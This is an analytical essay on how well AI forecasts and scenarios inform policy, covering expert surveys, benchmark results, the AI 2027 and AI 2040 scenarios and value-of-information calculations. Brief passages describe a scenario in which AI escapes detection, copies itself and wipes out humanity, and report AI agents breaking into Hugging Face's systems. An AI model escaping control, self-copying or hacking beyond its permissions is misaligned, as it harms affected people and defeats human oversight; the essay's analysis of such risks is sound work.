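Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than forecasts that simply assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute explains that such methods suit many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat extending the trend. A policymaker who commissions a forecast of AI progress should therefore ask how and why it differs from a simple extrapolation.

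The AI experts were both more accurate about AI and more worried about extinction than the superforecasters. The institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, which counts against treating the experts' accuracy as support for their worry. With so few AI questions resolved, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship, but for now the accuracy results don't support either higher or lower estimates of the risk.

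### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

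That jump looks less dramatic in absolute numbers. A reader of the institute's post points out that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them. Going from three problems to five is real progress, but the sample is small for judging a five-year forecast.

The panel's forecasts of task length began to look too low even sooner. In April and May 2026, the institute asked how far METR's measure would rise by the end of the year, with success required 80% of the time instead of half. The measure stood at 1.5 hours when the survey began. Experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result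 of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the growth that the panel expected by December had already happened.

In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with results. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted. The actual score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters had also expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Todd has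 a reason to favour the conclusion in his title, because he had argued in March 2025 that general AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also reports that most of his own wrong forecasts had predicted slower progress than occurred.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts assumed a rate between the old one and the new one, but the new rate continued. He also misread benchmark scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will guess far too low. Sarma and colleagues report a past pattern that can help forecasters: models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

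These explanations fit benchmarks better than the economy. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Some famous predictions about AI at work expected change too soon. The anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of the five settled predictions on its list as failures, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks prominent predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. But it shows that people err in both directions, as does the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the pace predicted in their own scenario, and later at about 75%.

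People have predicted how soon AI would match humans at forecasting itself. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) cites two predictions from 2025. Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute thought AI had probably matched skilled humans on the institute's own test, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The latest results from Metaculus, published on December 1 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are similar. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

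Cowen was much closer to being right, but better AI forecasters do not yet solve the problem of long-range forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions in the institute's test have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse when the institute tried them on conditional questions ("if this law passes, how likely is that outcome?"). The institute ran that trial about a year earlier, with older models, and is preparing a new one.

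### Dates for general AI

No forecast of human-level AI has resolved in the same way, so the only evidence is how the predicted dates have moved. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the first three rounds used nearly identical questions. Respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people and, in a separate question, when every occupation could be fully automated.

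| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 figures come from a survey of 1,580 researchers, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, when the answers were already well over a year old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, notes that only about 10% of those invited replied and that researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

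The two columns are hard to reconcile. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, but researchers put the second milestone 56 years after the first. They were asked when the occupations could be automated, not when they would be, so the gap isn't explained by Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. AI Impacts does not know why the difference is so large. Until someone explains it, neither date deserves much weight as a forecast.

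Forecasts have sometimes moved later as well as earlier. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013, respondents gave an even chance of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' respondents gave a later date in 2016, though the two surveys asked different people. An analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has also revised estimates in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the analyst became less confident that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028, because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimates again after several models beat the analyst's expectations.

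Sarma and colleagues report, in rounded figures, that the expected wait for general AI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five by 2025, which implies a date of about 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", dates about four years apart. Compared with 2030, the date for the more demanding milestone may have slipped slightly.

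Other definitions make a larger difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if they do, expects it around 2050, while superforecasters expect it in 2047. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, in which 22.3% said that general AI already exists. The poll defined general AI more loosely, as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

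The panel's date is also a forecast of what panellists will say, which is easy to confuse with a forecast of AI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after readers objected to how it had presented one such question, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

Older predictions give another reason for caution. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away. The newest survey medians also fall in this range. 2042 was 18 years away when AI Impacts asked its question, and the panel's dates of 2050 and 2047 were 24 and 21 years away. That could be a coincidence, and modern forecasters have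 far more data than their predecessors. But people with no special insight would also be expected to give dates in that range.

This record supports the low rating that Sarma and colleagues give to exact dates. They also distrust economic forecasts. They rate trends in computing power higher because these follow from the economics of hardware. They give weight to investment, because investors risk their own money, and to the regular relation between a model's size and its performance. They take the general shift towards earlier dates seriously because surveys, prediction platforms and computing-based models all show it.

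This last argument assumes that the methods are fairly independent, which is doubtful. The largest shift in the researcher surveys came between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and people on Metaculus saw the same product and read the same news. If both groups overreacted, their agreement would be weak evidence. Investment is also hard to interpret, since some members of the institute's panel attribute the boom in data centres to a bubble. The trend in computing power is more reliable, but it measures only the resources going into AI, so a government still needs another way to estimate the results.

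### From faster progress to greater risk

The record gives planners good reason to allow for AI capabilities arriving well before the median forecast, at least where a benchmark can measure them. It is less clear what the same errors mean for the risk of catastrophe. Leaving aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems, the risk over the century is

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(general AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe, given general AI)

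Benchmark results mainly affect estimates of the first factor. The panel's median expert already puts that at 80%, so raising it to 100% would increase the product by only a quarter. The tournament experts' median extinction risk of 3%, for example, would become 3.75%. For faster progress to increase the risk much more, it would have to raise the second factor, for example by leaving less time for safety research. It might also lower that factor if early and obvious dangers frightened governments into acting. Nobody has a track record of forecasting which effect would be larger.

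Over a short period the first factor matters far more. As a hypothetical example, if better evidence raised the chance of a dangerous capability by 2030 from 10% to 40%, the risk of a resulting disaster by then would quadruple, provided nothing else changed. The benchmark surprises are therefore more informative about risk in the next few years than about risk over the century. However, it is a big assumption that nothing else would change, because defenders also use AI and companies may withhold a model that tests show to be dangerous.

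The median researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023, according to Portfolio. Over the same period, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved five years closer. These forecasts of faster progress don't show whether researchers were right to become more worried.

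Some forecasts of harm can be checked soon. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of reaching 2030 without any of these catastrophes would be 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. Reaching 2030 without one would then be fairly strong evidence that the experts had overestimated the danger. It would be weaker evidence if most of the risks shared a few causes, since avoiding one cause by luck could then prevent many catastrophes. Checking the forecasts would also require agreement on whether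 a catastrophe had happened, which would be easy to establish for a million deaths but could be heavily disputed for damage to democracy.

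## Scenarios and the weight they can bear

People write scenarios to work out how an AI catastrophe might begin, who would notice first and what anyone could do about it. An expert's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 includes none of this. A planner who follows events month by month may find that two of her assumptions cannot both hold, or that an agency would need a power it doesn't have. She can learn this even from a scenario that will probably never happen, which is the main difference between a scenario and a forecast. The danger is that readers find the scenario convincing and plan as if it were going to happen.

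### The price of detail

The probabilities of a scenario's steps multiply, as they do in a risk model. With ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. Every step is likely, but the whole story probably won't happen. Each detail that the writer adds can only lower the probability further, yet it often makes the story more believable.

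The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect in *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of people chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional forecasters made the same mistake at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off, and their average was 0.47%. The invasion gave people a reason for the break, so the combination seemed more likely than the break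 alone, which is impossible.

Tversky and Kahneman also found that such errors became much rarer when they asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reader can do the same with a scenario by asking how many of 100 worlds that reach step three would go on to step four.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities has limits as an objection. If only four of the ten steps matter to the decision, the relevant figure may be closer to 0.8⁴, or 41%. Other scenarios may also lead to the same ending. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios with a 2% chance each would together give that ending a 40% chance. Calm futures are scenarios too, and Zvi Mowshowitz remarks in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a scenario without any unlikely events is itself even more unlikely.

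Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry's claims, argued in May 2025 that the scenario in *AI 2027* needs several hard advances within about two years, and that multiplying their probabilities leaves a tiny chance of getting all of them. This is a fair objection to the date, but the advances are not independent. A company that had made one of them would probably be closer to the next. Nate Silver made the same mistake of treating the steps as independent when he estimated Trump's chances in 2015. Marcus's argument is a weaker objection to the danger, because the same advances could arrive in 2032.

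### When the "if" drops out

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann described another way to misuse scenarios in *If and Then* (2007), a critique of the ethics of nanotechnology. He objected to arguments that start with a mere possibility, such as a device that could enhance the human brain, and then treat it as a fact when claiming that its consequences need attention now. If A would lead to B, and A could happen, it follows only that B could happen. Nordmann also thought that ethical concern was limited, so people who devoted it to imagined futures would neglect problems they already had.

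Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that if ethicists avoided everything speculative, science would proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She considered the question of whether a problem is speculative a distraction, and thought people should attend to whatever matters most, whether present or possible.

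Roache and Nordmann can both be right. Roache has a good case against a ban on speculative subjects, since a small chance of an enormous harm may deserve more attention than a minor harm that is certain, and nobody can tell how small the chance is without looking into it. But her argument still depends on Nordmann's "if", because deciding what matters most requires weighing each harm by its likelihood, and for AI those probabilities are disputed.

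A speaker can at least make clear that a warning is conditional. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee what he feared would happen if companies automated all of AI research, and gave about a 50% chance that they would do so by the end of 2028. A senator who thought 10% more realistic could discount the warning accordingly. Journalists tend to be less careful. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes *AI 2027* as a report "predicting dire outcomes", although one of its two endings is meant to be hopeful.

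### How Kokotajlo's team built *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China brings its AI research under state control and plans to steal OpenBrain's model. During 2027, OpenBrain's systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at every task. The scenario has two endings, a "race" ending in which AI wipes out humanity and a "slowdown" ending in which a small group of people keeps control.

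The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on trends in computing power and benchmark scores, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, which presumably helped it find readers and made the conjunction problem worse.

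*AI 2027* is both a scenario and a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess and say their goal is "predictive accuracy". In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but people can learn more from a specific hypothesis even when it is unlikely. The team therefore aimed for the most plausible story it could write at that level of detail.

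In November 2025 the team added a note to correct a common misunderstanding. When the scenario came out, the writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for general AI to arrive, but their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if someone gives 2026 an 8% chance, 2027 17%, 2028 14% and 2029 11%, and spreads the rest over later years, the total reaches 50% at the end of 2029, so that is the median. The most likely year is still 2027, even though there is an 83% chance that general AI arrives in a different year.

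The pace of events after that is just as uncertain. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the changes they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so they might take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. A legislature could hold hearings, pass a law and amend it in five years, but in ten weeks it could only use powers it already had.

### The model behind the date

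The date came partly from a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of a company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version started from METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, and estimated when this would reach the level that a superhuman coder needs. The model gave considerable weight to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. This assumption has some basis, since an AI that can manage a month-long project may need few new skills for a two-month one, whereas going from one hour to two might require several.

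The curve has a strange property, however. If the first doubling takes a time T, then all the later ones together, however many there are, add only a limited amount:

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

In the model, AI can complete tasks of infinite length after ten times T. The starting point hardly matters. As an invented example, T could be five months, and one AI could be ten doublings short of a superhuman coder while another is twenty doublings short, making it about a thousand times worse than the first.

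| | Ten doublings short | Twenty doublings short |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes five months | 50 months | 100 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 33 months | 44 months |

With a constant doubling time, the weaker AI arrives more than four years later. On the superexponential curve, the delay is only 11 months, so the date depends much more on the shape of the curve than on what present systems can do.

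*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) makes this curve a main target, arguing that neither theory nor past data justifies it. titotal reports that Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication, agreed with parts of it and promised several changes. Lifland had also released a revised model shortly before publication, which titotal thought met some of the objections but not most.

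The remaining disagreement was about whether to use such a model at all. Lifland thought it the least bad one available, and he wanted people to see where his estimates came from. titotal objected to people making life decisions based on it. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly reply to titotal, gives Lifland some support. Its writer ran the published code, found the superexponential curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero, which nobody could do with an expert's hunch. But the least bad model may still be too weak to base a decision on, especially one that depends on whether the date is 2027 or 2032.

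Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a substantially new model in December 2025 and further updates in April and August 2026. Its members' dates moved later during 2025, and by February 2026 Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was the early 2030s and Kokotajlo's was 2029. In September 2026 Kokotajlo told the Senate there was an even chance that all of AI research would be automated by the end of 2028, an earlier date for what sounds like a harder task. A good forecaster should revise in both directions, but a government that had built its plans around any one of these dates would have had to rebuild them within about a year.

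Changing the dates would not fix all of the story's weaknesses. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts the fast timeline for the sake of argument. He objects that the leading AI rapidly acquires godlike economic and destructive powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays much the same. Yet the story also has AI transforming medicine and technology, and people with access to such medicine should be much harder to kill with an engineered virus. The objection is about whether one step follows from another, which is the kind of question scenarios are best suited to raising, and it doesn't depend on any probability.

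### Marking the story against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's account of 2025 with what had happened. SWE-bench Verified, in the first row, tests AI on real software problems.

| | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
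| Leading company's head start on US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Their overall figure of 65% of the predicted pace is an average over categories of prediction. A simple average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, and they did not want that one subject to dominate. A later grading also put the pace at about 75%. On METR's measure, progress almost exactly matched the path that the model should have produced, but was only 66% of the pace shown in an erroneous graph that the team had circulated.

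If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moves the rise to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario's revenue prediction for 2026 seems closer to being met than its capability prediction. In the scenario, the leading company has $55 billion in annualised revenue in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined $100 billion by July, so at least one of them had $50 billion or more. In a central version of the model, AI can complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR's figure in May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which would have to double more than five times to reach 120 hours by December, or about once every six weeks.

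This is a respectable record for such a specific story, although Kokotajlo and colleagues graded it themselves and concede that at least one of the correct predictions was already true when they published. But it tests the part of the scenario that is easiest to get right. They say they based 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends in a straight line, and that their uncertainty grows sharply afterwards, when AI begins to speed up AI research. The loss of control and the crisis with China both come after that point, so a correct revenue forecast for 2025 is little evidence about either.

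Events have partly tested one later step. In the entry for January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that its model could hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection if it escaped. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The break-in makes the hacking part of that step more credible. It doesn't show that an AI could survive on its own for long, and the scenario also leaves that in doubt.

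### Readers in Washington

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) puts the scenario's readership in the millions, including Vice President JD Vance, who told *The New York Times* in May 2025 that he had read it. The scenario describes the dangers of a race with China, but when Vance was asked in the same interview about pausing AI development, he said that he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on if the United States stopped.

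The scenario may still have affected him, since an official can take a risk more seriously without changing his policy. Showing that it changed a decision would require evidence of what the official would otherwise have done, such as an earlier draft of an order or an adviser's testimony. No such evidence about *AI 2027* has become public. The administration's order of June 2026 kept safety reviews voluntary, which is far from the strict oversight that Kokotajlo's group favours.

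The Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, at which Kokotajlo testified, shows how hard it is to separate the influence of a story from that of events. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the Hugging Face break-in featured prominently in the hearing. Kokotajlo asked for much more transparency and for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research, which he said takes up about half of the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use. He suggested 10% as an example.

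Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and preferred to discuss how to make companies pay for the damage their agents cause, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* (2026). Such a liability rule needs no scenario, because it applies once damage has happened. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. *AI 2027* may well have helped Kokotajlo get his invitation, but the break-in gave the senators something to legislate about.

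### Several futures at once

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five contrasting core scenarios, each of which splits into two paths, for ten endings in all. The scenarios differ in whether AI that automates research brings rapid growth in capability or progress levels off, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced systems. CFG had outside experts criticise the drafts and consulted other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*.

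CFG aims to show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, without predicting which future will happen. For example, a government has to worry about a company's power if that company alone controls the best AI, but about the least careful company if dozens control it. A measure that helps in both cases is robust in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and CFG identifies some candidates, such as stronger cybersecurity and institutions that can absorb shocks.

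CFG chose the two variables, so all ten endings might omit a future that depended on something else, such as a financial crash that bankrupted the leading companies. A planner also can't assume the ten are equally likely just because each fills a similar number of pages. If a measure helps in nine and does serious harm in the tenth, she still needs some idea of how likely the tenth is. Readers of *AI 2027* can compare it with Narayanan and Kapoor's much slower future, and the two teams have since issued a joint statement of what they agree on.

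Experiments give some reason to prefer several scenarios to one. Before the American election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and they then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker reported that business students who worked with contrasting scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities. That is usually an improvement, because people's ranges tend to be too narrow. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf also found that management students who used scenario planning were less swayed by how a problem was presented.

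In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, who later led the research on superforecasters, describes a study in which political experts fared worse. After working through many possible futures for Canada and Japan, they rated each one so likely that the probabilities added up to more than 100%. The open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

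These findings are reasonably consistent. Imagining a future makes it seem more likely. People who consider several contrasting futures become less sure of any single outcome, but they may then overestimate the likelihood of each one. An organiser can guard against this by making participants assign probabilities that add up to 100%. None of the experiments involved AI or serving ministers, so they are only a rough guide to how *AI 2027* affected its readers.

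### Writing out how a policy would work

Scenarios can also test a policy. Kokotajlo's group wants people who propose AI policies to write out, step by step, what would happen if a government adopted their proposals. Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny" and discussed it on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

The Gottheimer bill shows how a scenario might be useful. Suppose that four companies submit new models to the NSA in the same month, and the agency has enough specialists to test only two. It extends its deadline to 60 days and still runs out of time. Under the bill, the developers of the untested models could then generally release them. This scenario raises the question of how many testers the NSA would have, which Congress can consider without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

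The group's own test case is far more ambitious. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for governments, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". The United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Both countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace 98.5% of the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. From the mid-2030s, they hold AI at about the level of the most brilliant humans and use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. The plan assumes that either side may cheat with the missing 1.5%, but the team calculates that cheating would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

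In the story, America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would. This makes it useful for testing whether the agreement could survive Chinese cheating, but much less useful for testing whether it could survive opposition in Congress. A reader commenting on the launch of *AI 2040* similarly asks why politicians who came to believe that superintelligence was near and dangerous would leave it to private companies instead of taking them over. The story leaves out a government takeover, though voters might prefer that option in an election campaign.

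Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who once worked for the British government, objects to scenarios as a form. He argues that a scenario locks readers into its writers' assumptions, that its detail can create a false sense of coherence, and that it is easy to design one that favours a chosen outcome. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his criticisms at length and replies that designing such a scenario is very hard. While writing the plan, the team often found that ideas they liked conflicted with other parts of the story, and had to choose between them. This is an advantage over a list of recommendations, in which such conflicts can go unnoticed. But a consistent story can still rest on false premises, and Krier disputes several of Plan A's economic assumptions, including growth of 50% a year by 2032.

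He also complains that the format mixes description, prediction and recommendation. The team largely concedes this, calling it an inherent difficulty that they wish they had handled better. The year in the title, 2040, is an example. *Introducing Plan A*, which gives only Alexander's own view, says the story places the final leap to superintelligence "just for narrative flow" soon after people hand the highest level of control to AI. If the AI systems of the time wanted until 2100 to be sure of safety, he thinks people should give it to them. A minister who took the year in the title as a recommendation could be wrong by 60 years about what Alexander recommends.

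Another criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes when one country thinks the other is doing something unsafe. Each side could respond by destroying the other's most valuable AI investments, so the critique compares the arrangement to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. One of the plan's writers replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one. Until then, the countries would have to improvise case by case, which he still considers a significant improvement on having no agreement.

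## When an analysis changes a decision

A minister can trust a forecast or find a scenario convincing and still do what she would have done without it. The decision value of an analysis is how much better she can expect her decision to turn out because she has it. An analysis has decision value only if at least one of its possible results would change her choice. This test is stricter than the word "actionable" suggests, because a study can reach a surprising conclusion about a terrible danger and still fail it.

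She can apply the test before anyone pays for the study by listing its possible results and what she would do after each. If she would do the same thing whatever the result, the study cannot help with this decision, though it may help with another.

### What better information is worth

Suppose that an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, and that a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve the loss. If the probability of the disaster is p, the expected cost in billions is 100p without the safeguard and 1 + 50p with it. The safeguard therefore lowers the expected cost if p is above 2%.

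The minister thinks p is equally likely to be 0.4% or 3%, which happen to be close to the medians that superforecasters and AI experts gave for extinction in the 2022 tournament.

| Risk | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 3 | 2.5 |
| Average (1.7%) | 1.7 | 1.85 |

If she has to decide now, she does best to go without the safeguard, at an expected cost of 1.7. If a study could first tell her the true risk, she would buy the safeguard only at 3%. Her expected cost would then be the average of 0.4 and 2.5, which is 1.45. The study is therefore worth 1.7 − 1.45 = 0.25, or $250 million. In general,

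value of information = minₐ E[C(a)] − E[ minₐ E[C(a) | result] ]

where C(a) is the cost of choosing option a and E stands for the expected value. The first term is the lowest expected cost she can reach by deciding now. The second is the average of the lowest expected costs she can reach after each possible result.

Real studies are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. A study that gives the right figure 80% of the time would be worth $120 million, and one that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing. The weaker study would still move her estimate, to 1.96% or 1.44%, but she would decline the safeguard either way.

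Now suppose that the risk is somewhere between 5% and 25%. The safeguard is worth adopting anywhere in that range, so a better estimate would not change her decision, even if experts disagree about where in the range the risk lies.

### Which disputes matter

Whether a disagreement about risk changes a decision depends on the price of the safeguard. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, on opposite sides of the 2% line. If both accepted that a safeguard would halve a loss of 100, the sceptics would pay up to 0.06 for it and the concerned group up to 10. Both would buy it below 0.06 and refuse it above 10. Between those prices, which differ by a factor of more than 160, the decision depends on which group's estimate is used.

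People who agree on a forecast may still disagree about policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently, and that they have different options.

A rough estimate is sometimes enough to change a decision. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year, even with no weight given to the welfare of future generations. For comparison, Jones calculates that the United States gave up about 4% of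 GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't name the exact amount to spend, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

If Jones is right, halving or doubling the estimated risk would not change the advice to spend more. But the 5% figure is the value of removing the whole risk. If the money removed only a tenth of it, the justified amount would fall to 0.5% of GDP, and if nobody knew how to spend the money usefully, the amount would fall to zero. Jones himself says the result depends on how effective the spending is.

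His calculation at least depends on the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe a form of the argument that does not. Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives. If the loss is infinite, any measure that helps at all is justified, however burdensome, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. Estimating the probability then doesn't help anyone decide, because no estimate above zero could change the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God.

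They also think people mostly cite such probabilities to signal that some experts consider the risk significant. A minister who reads both 1% and 0.01% as "some risk" gains nothing from the work that went into distinguishing them.

### What a probability leaves out

The safeguard in the example came with a known effect, which real policies seldom do. If it costs c and prevents a share e of a loss L, it pays when

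p > c / (e × L)

If a safeguard costs 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100, it is worth adopting when the probability of that loss is above 2%. If it would prevent only a twentieth of the loss, the probability must be above 20%, and if it would make matters worse, it is never worth adopting. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast of 20% alone leaves out how much of the loss the safeguard would prevent, which matters as much as the probability.

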